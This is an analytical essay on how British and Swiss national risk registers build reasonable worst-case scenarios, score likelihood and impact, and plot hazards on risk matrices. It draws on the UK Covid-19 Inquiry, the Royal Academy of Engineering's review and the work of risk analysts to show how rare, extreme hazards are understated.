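| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
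|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The department based the smaller scenario on the 2002–2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease. Its expert committee on dangerous pathogens had advised in 2013 that a similar outbreak was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate its impact. The outbreak in the 2019 scenario stayed small partly because officials assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the disease under control.

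Covid-19 was caused by another coronavirus, but it spread around the world. It killed about 51,000 people in the UK in the first six months, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026). That is 255 times the death toll in the 2019 scenario for an emerging disease and about a sixteenth of the toll in the influenza scenario.

The influenza scenario was much deadlier than those first six months, even allowing for the lives that lockdown saved. The country was therefore unprepared for some reason other than officials leaving out extreme scenarios. Their list lacked a disease that could reach pandemic scale and that a government might still try to suppress.

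In the influenza scenario, officials left out measures to reduce the number of infections because they thought the effect was too hard to predict. This gave planners good reason to prepare for deaths and staff absences, but little reason to prepare for mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine. Emma Reed, a health official whose job included pandemic preparedness, told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or tracing with her. Hancock said it was a failure of "doctrine" to assume that the government could not limit the spread. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only partly agreed, because he thought it was also sensible to plan for what to do if everything else failed.

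The UK Covid-19 Inquiry listed reliance on a single scenario first among five major flaws in the assessments. It accepted that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, and that including both scenarios was rational. But it called the lack of a scenario for a new disease at pandemic scale "a fundamental error", and rejected claims that Covid-19 had been unforeseeable. SARS and Middle East respiratory syndrome had already shown that a new coronavirus could spread between countries and kill. The finding seems fair, and it doesn't depend much on hindsight, because officials had already listed a SARS-like disease and only needed to ask what would happen if contact tracing failed.

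Planners needed scenarios for different kinds of pandemic as well as different sizes, so a wider range of influenza scenarios would not have solved this. The 2016 assessment marked upper and lower estimates beside the scored influenza scenario, but those were also for influenza.

Adding a scenario helps only if someone plans for it. Between 2008 and 2019, the assessments repeatedly said that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan and received only interim plans belonging to public health agencies. It was not convinced that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

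People may also treat the scenario as a forecast, a danger Deirdre Hine raised in her official review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that former cabinet secretary Mark Sedwill told the Inquiry the government was slow to act in early 2020 because it was too focused on how likely the worst-case scenario was.

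### The unknown pathogen

In the 2022 assessment, officials replaced influenza with a new pathogen of any type. The entry, as reported in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Pandemic* (2024), describes an unmitigated pandemic in which 4% of people with symptoms need hospital care and 2.5% die. In the 2025 register's version, half the population falls ill, with 1.34 million hospitalisations and 840,000 deaths, according to the pandemic strategy of the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC).

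These figures are very close to the old ones for influenza. Half the population is about 33.5 million people, and 2.5% of them is about 840,000. The same 2.5% gives 750,000 deaths among the 30 million casualties in the 2016 scenario, and 820,000 among the 32.8 million in the 2019 one. Officials kept the severity of influenza but no longer named the disease. A disease that made as many people ill and killed 10% of them would cause about 3.35 million deaths.

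In the 2026 register, the UK government again assumes that up to 50% of people have symptoms, though it notes that the share could be higher or lower. It gives the scenario a 5–25% chance of occurring within five years and rates the impact as catastrophic. The unknown disease is often called "Disease X", a World Health Organization term for a pathogen that nobody has identified yet.

A scenario broad enough to cover any pathogen is harder to use. In an earlier online edition of the register, the Cabinet Office described the pandemic as "respiratory" but with an "unassumed transmission route". A hospital preparing for a respiratory disease would want masks and ventilation, but these would do little against a disease spread by mosquitoes or dirty water.

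Officials have kept a separate, smaller scenario for emerging diseases. In the Cabinet Office's *Outbreak of an emerging infectious disease*, also from an earlier edition, the disease doesn't spread easily between people, and isolation and contact tracing control it within two to six months. But the entry now includes a warning that the disease would cause a large epidemic or a pandemic if it weren't contained. Such a warning before 2020 would have alerted planners to the case they had missed.

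The UKHSA has gone further, with separate scenarios for an influenza pandemic, a coronavirus pandemic and a contained outbreak of bird flu. The bird flu outbreak infects 2,000 people and kills 500. The coronavirus pandemic causes 10 million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths in the first year. This range is much closer to what the Inquiry wanted. But the agency assumes that the new coronavirus is about as severe as the last one, and that a vaccine is ready in around three months. In 2020, vaccination in Britain began more than ten months after the first confirmed cases, so three months is optimistic for a worst case.

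The agency did not score Disease X. It expects such a disease to resemble one of its existing scenarios, though it accepts that it might not. It also considered its method unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. The register uses a similar method, so two parts of the same government disagree about whether such a method can assess an unknown pathogen.

### The engineers' case for several scenarios

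In January 2021, the Royal Academy of Engineering began the first external review of the 2019 method. It consulted more than 130 people and organisations involved in the assessment, collected 17 case studies from industry and government, and made 13 recommendations. It published the lessons in *Building resilience*.

For each high-level risk, the Academy recommended considering the worst case and several other plausible scenarios. For a flood, assessors could vary the duration and depth, whether it hits an urban or rural area, and whether it cuts off power or causes landslides. They could then look for preparations that would be useful in most scenarios, and for warning signs that one scenario was becoming more likely than the others. Britain's electricity system operator plans this way, using four scenarios for energy supply and demand up to 2050.

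The engineers also wanted officials to challenge the assumption that a plan for a severe event will cover milder ones. Britain, for example, had planned for 820,000 deaths from influenza, but many of those plans were little help against Covid-19, which killed fewer people and which the government chose to suppress.

The Academy's more radical proposal was to replace likelihood with preparedness on one axis of the risk matrix. Assessors would work out the range of harm across several scenarios, then judge how well the country could prevent, withstand and recover from it. Risks with high impact and low preparedness would take priority. The Academy tested the idea on flooding, and the environment department took part.

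This would stop people from dismissing rare extreme hazards only because they are unlikely. But the country is badly prepared for almost every imaginable extreme event, so ministers would still need some idea of likelihood to choose which to prepare for. The Academy accepted that likelihood is useful for natural hazards with good records, and for risks where the response cannot be scaled up quickly.

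The Academy says that officials implemented many of its recommendations in the 2022 round. Departments now update risk assessments several times a year as new evidence arrives, which the UK government (2025) considers the most significant change. The government has also begun to write plans for individual catastrophic risks, with trigger points for when an emergency might become catastrophic, which should help when an event is more severe than its scenario.

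Progress on the number of scenarios is harder to see. In 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry welcomed the broader disease scenarios but found that the government had not clearly explained how it would implement the Academy's advice more fully. It recommended moving away from single worst-case scenarios altogether. The government broadly agreed with the Inquiry's recommendations, but in the 2026 register it still scores the worst plausible version of each risk and plots impact against likelihood.

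### Why planners want a single scenario

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, defended the older approach before the Inquiry. She said it was not reasonable to plan for everything that could happen. Officials used the scenarios to decide which capabilities the country needed, and expected to adapt them quickly in a real emergency. Several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources, and her unit "did not realistically have the capacity".

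Planners also need a single figure, because a health department cannot order medicine for between 2,000 and 60 million patients. And preparing for extremes can absorb unlimited resources, because a worse version is always possible. A government that doubled its hospital capacity to prepare for 840,000 deaths could then be asked to double it again for 3.35 million, and the money would probably save more lives elsewhere.

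The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection adds that a concrete story avoids the false precision of a probabilistic model and makes a risk easier to discuss with politicians and the public. The Academy warned that readers given several scenarios may assume that one of them is the most likely, or that nothing outside them can happen.

These are good reasons to buy equipment for only one scenario, but weaker reasons to assess only one. A department could size its stockpile for the reasonable worst case and still describe a more extreme version in a paragraph, as the Swiss do, so that ministers know what they have chosen not to prepare for. Some preparations for the extreme version also cost little, such as deciding in advance which services to keep running if half the staff are absent.

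The extra work need not be great either. The 2019 assessment covered more than 130 risks, so adding two scenarios for each would have meant writing more than 260, but adding two for only the ten most severe risks would have meant writing 20.

### When several risks strike together

A single scenario also leaves out other emergencies that might happen at the same time. The 2019 guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry disclosed distinguishes two ways risks can combine. Linked risks happen at about the same time because they share a cause or one causes the other. For example, a severe storm makes river flooding more likely. Compound risks have no common cause, but one makes the other much more harmful, as when heavy snow arrives during a fuel shortage.

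Departments had to name the linked and compound risks for each scenario, but nobody scored the combinations, because the method assessed only single events. One practical reason is the number of combinations, since 130 risks can form 8,385 pairs and 357,760 groups of three.

Assessing risks separately can make a combination of them look much rarer than it is. Suppose a severe storm occurs in one year out of 20 and a major river flood in one year out of 50. If the two were unrelated, both would happen in the same year about once in 1,000 years. But if half of all major floods came in years with a severe storm, both would happen in the same year about once in 100 years, ten times as often.

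Plans that each work alone can also fail when emergencies coincide. The plan for heavy snow may assume that gritting lorries have fuel, while the plan for a fuel shortage assumes that tankers can use the roads. This matters especially in the most destructive events, when several systems are likely to fail at once.

Officials knew about the gap before the pandemic. In July 2019 Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to Hammond that the method did not capture connections between risks well enough, and she agreed that this was something to explore. Covid-19 then showed that the response to an emergency can cause a second one. The UK economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. In 2022 a government board on pandemic planning noted that officials had still not fully assessed the risks of such measures.

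The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found no apparent reference to interconnected risks in the 2022 assessment. The linked scenarios in the 2026 register are a clear improvement. The UKHSA assesses one combination, a winter in which influenza, norovirus and other seasonal infections put pressure on hospitals at the same time.

Governments can also look for dangerous combinations without listing every cause. In a study for Britain's National Infrastructure Commission, described by the Royal Academy of Engineering, researchers modelled failures at single points in the electricity and digital networks, whatever the cause, and traced the effects on water, rail and roads. This can reveal a weakness that a storm, a cyber attack or an unfamiliar hazard might all expose. But the researchers had little data on how the networks depend on one another, so they usually had to assume that equipment relied on whatever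 was nearby.

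## How likelihood and impact are scored

Once a department has written its reasonable worst-case scenario, assessors score how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Britain scores each from 1 to 5. Most scores represent about five times the likelihood or harm of the score below, so ordinary accidents and national disasters fit on one chart. But the lowest likelihood score covers everything under 0.2%, and the highest impact score covers everything above 1,000 deaths, so a very unlikely and very destructive hazard falls in an open-ended band on both scales.

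### The British likelihood bands

British officials estimate the chance that a scenario will happen at least once within a set period, which in the 2026 register is five years for non-malicious risks and two years for malicious ones. The table shows the five likelihood bands and the annual probabilities they imply.

| Score | Chance within the period | Annual probability if non-malicious (5 years) | Annual probability if malicious (2 years) |
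|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 1 in 2,500 | Under 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 98 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 39 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1 in 98 to 1 in 18 | 1 in 39 to 1 in 7.5 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1 in 18 | Over 1 in 7.5 |

To convert an annual probability p into the chance over T years, we start with the chance that nothing happens. This is 1 − p for one year and (1 − p)^T for T years, if p stays the same and the years are independent. So

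chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p)^T

British health officials used to put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year. Over five years, that gives 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%, which is within the 5–25% band where the 2026 register places a pandemic.

For small probabilities, multiplying p by T gives nearly the same answer. But at 20% a year, multiplication gives 100% over five years, when the correct figure is 67%. The formula also fails when the annual probability is rising. If an accident with a new technology had a constant annual probability of 1 in 1,000, its chance over five years would be 0.5%, which scores 2. If that probability doubled every year, the chance would be about 3%, which scores 3.

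A non-malicious hazard at the old screening floor of 1 in 100,000 a year has a 0.005% chance of occurring within five years. The upper limit of the lowest likelihood band is 0.2%, which is 40 times higher. Each of the next three bands spans a factor of five, so two of them together span a factor of 25, less than the lowest band alone. If the floor no longer applies, the lowest band has no lower limit.

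A hazard expected once in 3,000 years therefore gets the same likelihood score as one expected once in 90,000 years, although the first is 30 times more likely. In 2023, the lowest likelihood band also included a ship running aground and blocking a major port. A reader who saw only the scores could not tell whether a catastrophe with a likelihood of 1 was about as likely as the blocked port or far less likely.

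The different periods also make attacks look less likely than accidents with the same annual probability. Suppose an accident and an attack each have an annual probability of 1 in 300. The accident has a 1.7% chance of happening within five years and scores 3, while the attack has a 0.7% chance of happening within two years and scores 2. The UK government describes the two percentages as comparable and plots them on the same matrix, but they are comparable only if the reader remembers that one covers five years and the other two.

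The words for likelihood are also confusing, because the same range can have different names on different scales. In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK government calls a 5–25% likelihood "high". On the standard scale that British intelligence analysts use to put probabilities into words, the same range is "highly unlikely". The UK government explains that 25% is enough for the top score because every risk in the assessment is relatively unlikely. On the analysts' scale, everything up to 5% is a "remote chance", which covers the three lowest scores. If an analyst tells a department only that an attack is a remote chance, the department cannot tell whether to score it 1, 2 or 3.

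### Estimating likelihood without a record

Assessors can estimate the likelihood of a flood from river records. For hazards with few or no past cases, such as severe space weather, British departments combine expert analysis with whatever data and models they have. After the 2010 eruption of the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull disrupted society, officials reviewed natural hazards more widely and identified space weather as a risk. At their request, scientists wrote a set of scenarios, first published in 2012 and updated in 2020. *Development of Space Weather Reasonable Worst-Case Scenarios for the UK National Risk Assessment* describes these scenarios, each of which covers conditions in space that could disrupt a particular kind of infrastructure, such as the power grid.

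The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) describes how Swiss experts make their estimates. Between 6 and 25 people attend a workshop on each hazard. They first discuss the scenario and agree on assumptions, such as the area affected. Each expert then writes down an estimate before hearing anyone else's, so that the first speaker does not influence the rest. The moderators display the mean, median, lowest and highest figures, and the experts explain their reasoning, starting with those at the two extremes. They can then change their estimates. If they still cannot agree, the moderators take an average. This process is a version of the Delphi method, a common form of expert elicitation (the structured collection of specialists' judgements).

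Some workshops start from an existing estimate. Swiss experts use published research for solar storms and statistical models for earthquakes. For nuclear accidents, engineers can break the event into steps and estimate the probability of each. If a pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails on 1 in 100 of those occasions, both fail about once in 10,000 years. But if a flood disables both pumps once in 1,000 years, floods cause ten times as many double failures as independent faults do. The estimate can be far too low if the engineers overlook a shared cause like this.

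The choice of average matters much more for rare hazards than for common ones. Suppose three experts expect an event once in 100 years, once in 1,000 years and once in 100,000 years. The average interval is 33,700 years, but the average annual probability is 0.37%, or about once in 270 years. The median is once in 1,000 years. So the same three opinions can give results more than 100 times apart. The Federal Office for Civil Protection lets experts give likelihood as a number of years and allows either an average or the median when they disagree, but it does not specify which quantity to average. Averaging the probabilities is right for expected loss, because expected loss is proportional to probability.

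The Swiss then compare all the hazards in further workshops, where experts can correct estimates that look wrong beside the others. They can move an estimate by only one rating unit in either direction. This limit prevents large changes without good evidence, but a unit on the likelihood scale is a factor of about three, so if the first workshop was wrong by a factor of 100, the review could fix only a small part of the error. Officials also keep the previous edition's estimate if the scenario and basic assumptions have not changed and the responsible department still considers it appropriate.

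Switzerland has eight likelihood classes, ranging from events expected at least once in 30 years to events rarer than once in 30,000 years. Three whole classes and part of a fourth cover events that would all score 1 in Britain. Experts can also give a specific figure, which the Swiss then plot. This makes the scale much better at distinguishing rare hazards, provided the experts have some basis for choosing between once in 5,000 years and once in 50,000.

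### Plausibility instead of probability

Past attacks are a poor guide to future ones because attackers change their plans. British assessors weigh an attacker's intent against the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability, then convert the result into a percentage. The Federal Office for Civil Protection considers it impossible to say reliably how likely an attack is, so it scores plausibility instead.

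The Swiss score for the plausibility of an attack is the average of two indexes, each from 1 to 5. The first, intent and ability, covers intelligence about possible perpetrators and the record of similar attacks anywhere in the world, including foiled ones. The intelligence service usually assesses the intelligence about perpetrators, but the National Cyber Security Centre does so for cyberattacks. The second index, feasibility, covers the technical difficulty of the attack, such as obtaining materials, and the people, money and organisation it would take. Experts then review the result, which ranges from "hardly plausible" to "highly plausible".

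Averaging is a strange way to combine intent and feasibility, because an attack needs both a willing attacker and a workable method. A very low score for either should keep the result low. But if many groups wanted to carry out an attack that was practically impossible, intent could score 5 and feasibility 1, giving an average of 3, or "quite plausible". An easy attack that nobody wanted to carry out would also score 3. Experts can correct an absurd result in the review, but using the lower of the two scores would require less correction.

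The formula also understates how much a new technology can change the danger. Suppose a group already wants to carry out an attack, and a new tool makes it easy instead of extremely difficult. The feasibility index could rise from 1 to 5, but this would raise the average by only two points, even though the true probability could rise a thousandfold.

In the 2020 assessment, the Federal Office for Civil Protection rated seven of twelve malicious scenarios "quite plausible" because it considered them relatively easy to carry out but found no clear sign that anyone intended to do so. It rated a smallpox attack "hardly plausible" because it would be technically complex and relatively expensive. These ratings are useful for comparing attacks, but they are not numerical probabilities that can be multiplied by a number of deaths. The Swiss ranking by expected loss therefore leaves out attacks.

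The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Risk matrix and hazard files* (2026) has one chart for malicious hazards and another for the rest. In 2020, armed conflict appeared on neither chart because experts had not judged its plausibility, although it ranked first among all the scenarios for damage.

The Swiss approach more accurately reflects how much experts know, but the British one lets ministers compare an attack with an accident, which they have to do when they divide a budget. A percentage with a wide range around it would probably serve them better than a precise-looking percentage or a plausibility score that they cannot compare with anything else.

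### When countries give different estimates

Governments that face the same hazard can publish very different estimates of it. *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, a report from the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, compares how nine European countries and the reinsurance company Swiss Re assess electricity shortages, nuclear accidents, pandemics, severe space weather and volcanic eruptions. The report finds noteworthy differences in estimated likelihood and impact, even though the countries' exposure to these hazards is correlated.

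Countries that score the same hazard differently may all be right, because the risk itself can differ between them. An eruption in Iceland is more likely to send ash over Britain than over Switzerland. Solar storms disturb power grids more at high latitudes, so Norway has more reason to worry than Italy.

Governments may also be describing events of different sizes. Under the heavy-tailed distribution from the previous section, with a tail exponent of 1.2, an event that does ten times as much damage is about 16 times rarer. If one country's scenario was a moderate eruption and another's was ten times as destructive, their likelihoods could differ by more than a factor of ten even if their volcanologists agreed on how often eruptions of each size occur.

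To find out whether experts really disagree, we need to ask them about the same event. For example, each country could estimate the annual probability that a solar storm above a given strength will reach the Earth. Neither a country's latitude nor the condition of its power grid affects this probability, so any difference between the estimates must come from the evidence or how experts interpret it.

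Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection (2020) reported that, in light of new scientific findings, solar storms appeared much less frequent than in the 2015 analysis, although their consequences would still be significant. The Sun had hardly changed in five years, so most of the revision must reflect a change in scientific opinion. Assessments should be revised when the science changes, but this revision also means that the 2015 estimate was much less certain than a single point on a chart suggested.

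Governments could check for such problems with little effort by comparing their estimates with their neighbours' before publishing. If two countries' estimates for a shared hazard differ by a factor of ten, their experts can work out whether they chose different scenarios, have different exposure or disagree about the science. Only the last of these calls for more research. If the scenarios differ, the governments only need to say so when they publish.

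### Seven kinds of harm and one score

British assessors score harm in seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Most dimensions have several indicators. In the 2019 method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry disclosed, human welfare included deaths, injuries, evacuations, the need for shelter and the strain on services that deal with the dead. The behavioural indicators were public perception and outrage. The economy had only one indicator, the cost to the UK. For the 2022 round, officials added an indicator for the government's ability to deliver services, a lesson from Covid-19.

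The central unit scores each indicator from 0 to 5 according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm. The published limits for three of the indicators are as follows.

| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
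| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 (catastrophic) | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

These limits come from the 2023 register. The first casualty range should probably end at 16, since it overlaps with the next one and the other casualty limits are double those for deaths. The 2026 register seems to use the same scale. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, a "moderate" cyber attack in the new edition still means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions.

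Officials then combine the scores into one. The 2023 register does not explain how, although the method makes a great difference. Suppose a disaster scores 5 for human welfare and 1 in each of the other six dimensions. Its overall score is 5 if officials use the highest score but 1.6 if they use the average, which would make an event that killed thousands of people look minor or limited.

In its 2026 guide, the UK government describes the overall score as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions. The guide gives no formula, but this wording suggests a rule closer to taking the highest score than to averaging. Such a rule is better for extreme hazards, because modest effects on the environment or diplomacy do not lower the score of a hazard that kills many people. However, a disaster that is catastrophic in one dimension could then get the same score as one that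 is catastrophic in all seven. The rest of the country can still help after a chemical accident that kills 1,500 people in one town, but there may be nobody able to help after a disaster that also destroys the economy, essential services and public order.

### Why the top score has no upper limit

In Britain, a disaster that kills 300 people gets a higher score for deaths than one that kills 30. But a large industrial accident that kills 1,500 gets a 5, the top score, and so does the register's pandemic, which kills 840,000. An event that killed all 69 million residents would also get a 5.

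The upper limits for deaths at scores 1 to 4 are 8, 40, 200 and 1,000, each five times the last. If the pattern continued, a score of 5 would end at 5,000 deaths and a score of 6 at 25,000. The pandemic would score 9 and the death of the whole population would score 11. Officials instead give all seven levels from 5 to 11 a score of 5.

This may do little harm to emergency planning. Any event with more than 1,000 deaths would involve the whole government, and officials can read the scenario if they need the number. The Federal Office for Civil Protection argues that the high damage values of extreme, rare events can strongly influence priorities without concretely benefiting contingency planning. This argument has some merit, since a local council can't do much with the information that a disaster would score 11 instead of 9.

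The width of the scoring bands matters more when a government is deciding what to prevent or how to limit the damage. If a programme of vaccines and protective equipment reduced the deaths in a pandemic from 840,000 to 84,000, it would save 756,000 lives if the pandemic happened, but the score for deaths would stay at 5. A safety measure that reduced the deaths in an accident from 250 to 150 would save 100 lives and lower the score from 4 to 3. A government that judged the two by the change in score would wrongly choose the safety measure.

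Officials could fix this without changing the matrix. They could keep the top score for all catastrophic risks and print the estimated number of deaths beside it, rounded to the nearest power of ten. Planners who need only the score could ignore the extra figure.

### The Swiss price of harm

Swiss experts assess harm using 12 indicators, and the Federal Office for Civil Protection gives each unit of harm a price in Swiss francs (CHF), roughly what society would be willing to spend to avoid it. The office values a death at CHF 7.4 million, up from CHF 6.2 million in the previous method. It values a life-threatening injury at CHF 500,000, a day of emergency assistance for one person at CHF 250, and a day without an essential supply such as drinking water at CHF 500. The table applies these prices to a hypothetical flood.

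| Harm | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths | 100 × CHF 7.4 million | CHF 740 million |
| 10,000 people in emergency housing for 5 days | 50,000 × CHF 250 | CHF 12.5 million |
| 200,000 people without drinking water for 3 days | 600,000 × CHF 500 | CHF 300 million |
| Damaged buildings and emergency response | Direct cost | CHF 1 billion |
| Total | | About CHF 2.05 billion |

Since the costs add up, a disaster that causes many kinds of harm scores higher than one that causes only one of them. The total also has no upper limit. At CHF 7.4 million per death, 1,500 deaths cost about CHF 11 billion and a million deaths cost CHF 7.4 trillion, so a disaster that kills a million people counts as about 667 times worse.

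This works only if experts give a specific number of deaths. They can instead choose one of eight classes, and the highest class, for more than 10,000 deaths, has a standard value of 17,000. The Swiss calculate the value of a class as the square root of the product of its lower and upper limits. The top class has no upper limit, but the formula gives about 17,000 for a range of 10,000 to 30,000. If experts chose that class for a disaster that killed a million people, the calculation would leave out 98% of the deaths.

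Damage to national reputation, public confidence, cultural heritage and territorial integrity has no natural price, so experts choose a class from a written description, and officials assign it the value of the same class of property damage. The highest class is worth CHF 87 billion, equivalent to about 11,800 deaths. It includes both the lasting occupation of a significant part of Switzerland and an irreversible loss of confidence in government. Because the Swiss publish this figure, readers who disagree with it can substitute their own and recalculate the total, which they cannot do with a British impact score of 4.

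Prices based on small risks are also hard to apply to the largest disasters. Switzerland has about 9 million residents, so the death of all of them would cost about CHF 67 trillion, dozens of times the country's annual output. Nobody could pay that, and the figure excludes the loss of future generations. It is still useful for ranking the disaster far above a flood, but not as an estimate of what the country would spend.

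Switzerland and the UK also count deaths differently. Switzerland includes deaths that an event causes directly or indirectly, minus those that would have happened anyway. The UK government counts fatalities "directly attributable to the incident". The difference is small for a train crash, but in a long national power cut, many deaths could come later, from cold, dirty water or missed medical treatment, and a strict reading of the UK rule could leave them out. Departments may interpret the rule more broadly in practice.

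### What a score leaves out about the evidence

Two hazards can have the same likelihood score based on different kinds of evidence. Hydrologists may have put a flood in the 1–5% band after studying 150 years of measurements, while six specialists may have put a new kind of accident there after a long debate. More research would probably change the flood estimate very little, but it could move the accident up or down by several bands.

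According to the UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, each likelihood and impact score has a confidence rating based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions and outside factors that might change the result. Each risk's own page shows the uncertainty as lines on either side of the plotted point. But the main matrix, which compares all the risks, marks each one with just its number, so a reader who looks only at the matrix will think the flood and the accident are equally well understood.

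The omission can also bias the score itself. Suppose experts think an accident most likely has an annual probability of 1 in 10,000, but see a 10% chance that they have misunderstood the technology and that the true figure is 1 in 100. If they report their best guess, the chance over five years is 0.05%, which scores 1. If they take both possibilities into account, it is

0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 4.9% = 0.54%

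which scores 2. The overall chance is about 11 times the best guess, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts are wrong. For well-studied hazards the correction is usually small, since there is little chance of an error that large. For a hazard without precedent, it could matter more than anything else in the estimate.

Grouping risks also hides extremes in the matrix. Officials group some of the most sensitive risks, partly to protect secret information, and plot each group at the average of its members' scores. If a group contained one attack with an impact of 5 and two with an impact of 2, it would appear at 3, and readers would see a moderate risk even though one of the attacks was catastrophic. Plotting each group at its worst member's score would reveal more, but officials might reasonably object that it would also help attackers.

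Swiss officials keep the experts' individual estimates private and publish only the agreed value. This probably makes experts more willing to speak freely, but it hides how far apart their estimates were, which is the simplest sign of uncertainty. Publishing the lowest and highest estimates without names would solve this problem with almost no extra work, since the moderators already calculate both.

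### Harm in other countries

The UK government focuses on domestic impacts even when an event happens abroad. Foreign deaths can still affect the score indirectly, because the international dimension includes migration, damage to overseas development and violations of international law.

The scores can look odd because officials estimate the effects on Britain rather than on humanity as a whole. In the 2023 register, they gave "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK" an impact of 4, the same as river flooding. The effects of a nuclear strike on Britain could be limited if the strike was small and far away. Estimating these national effects makes sense for officials who have to plan for disrupted trade and stranded travellers.

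An impact score that counts only harm to Britain is the wrong measure for deciding how much to spend on preventing a global disaster. Suppose an event would kill 1% of the world's population, or about 82 million people, and strike every country equally. About 690,000 of the dead would be in Britain, which is enough for the top impact score, so the score would be the same whether or not the other 81 million people died.

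If officials using the Swiss system priced only the deaths of Swiss residents, they would count about 90,000 deaths, or CHF 670 billion. At the same price per life, deaths worldwide would come to about CHF 600 trillion, roughly 900 times as much. A prevention programme could therefore look too expensive to every government that assessed it separately, even if it would be an excellent investment for all of them together.

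## What the risk matrix does to rare extremes

After scoring a hazard, British officials plot it on the likelihood-impact matrix. Likelihood increases from left to right and impact from bottom to top, so a very unlikely and very destructive hazard goes in the top left corner. The 2026 matrix has three entries there: a nuclear accident in Britain, a release of radiation from a site abroad, and a group of large-scale chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

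### How the grid steers planning

Under the 2019 guidance, risks in the red zone of the matrix probably needed their own plans, and lesser risks could rely on generic ones. Officials judged severe but unlikely risks, which sat in the top left corner, case by case. Departments that wanted a specific plan for such a risk therefore had to argue for it, and those that didn't want to pay for one could argue that the generic plans were enough.

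Local planners use similar grids. Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF CRR Matrix* (2025) combines the national likelihood bands with four zones, from "low" to "critical".

People also use the matrix to decide which risks are worst. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), published by the BCI, the professional body for business continuity planners, names a pandemic and a failure of the water supply as the "most severe" risks facing the UK. Both score 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. But four other entries in the register also score 5 for impact and differ only in being rated less likely.

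The UK government's list of the most significant risks includes flooding, snow and heatwaves but neither of the nuclear accidents. It does include the large-scale attacks, which are in the same cell of the matrix as the accidents, so officials must have considered more than each risk's position on the matrix.

### Three hazards on the British scales

Suppose that hazard A has a 10% chance of killing 500 people within five years, and hazard B has a 0.1% chance of killing 5 million. Hazard C is as unlikely as B but would kill only 1,500. If deaths alone determine the impact score, the UK government's bands give these results:

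| Hazard | Chance | Deaths | Expected deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 500 | 50 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 0.1% | 5,000,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0.1% | 1,500 | 1.5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The British register does not multiply the two scores, but some users of risk matrices do. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes a method in which engineers multiply the scores they give each way a product can fail. Multiplying the scores here would give A a rating more than three times as high as B's, although B's expected toll is 100 times as large.

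Krisper objects that such scores are ordinal, meaning they only rank things, like finishing places in a race. The runner who comes fourth did not necessarily take twice as long as the one who came second, and multiplying their places by anything would be meaningless.

British scores contain a little more information than that, because most steps are about a factor of five. Adding such scores makes more sense than multiplying them, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But adding still puts A first, by 8 to 6, because the impact scale stops at 5. If the scale continued by factors of five, 5 million deaths would score 10 and B's total would be 11. B would then be three steps above A, a factor of 5³, or 125, which is close to the true factor of 100. Multiplying would still wrongly put A first on the longer scale, by 16 to 10.

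Hazards B and C are in the same cell, although B's expected toll is more than 3,000 times as large. A planner who saw only the grid would have no reason to treat them differently. Very different hazards also share cells in the real register. In the 2026 matrix, "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies" is in the same cell as heatwaves and all three kinds of flooding, partly because officials focus mainly on the effects on Britain.

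Open-ended bands can also cause mistakes about very frequent events. Krisper repeats an example from the risk analyst Tony Cox and colleagues, who used an American military standard to rate two machines. One spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, and the second gets a higher severity rating because each leak is larger. The second machine therefore looks worse, although the first spills 52.5 pounds a week.

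### What a consistent matrix would look like

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined how closely any risk matrix can match a ranking by expected loss. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix doesn't rank hazards within the same cell, and when two hazards are in different cells, the one with the higher rating may still have the lower expected loss.

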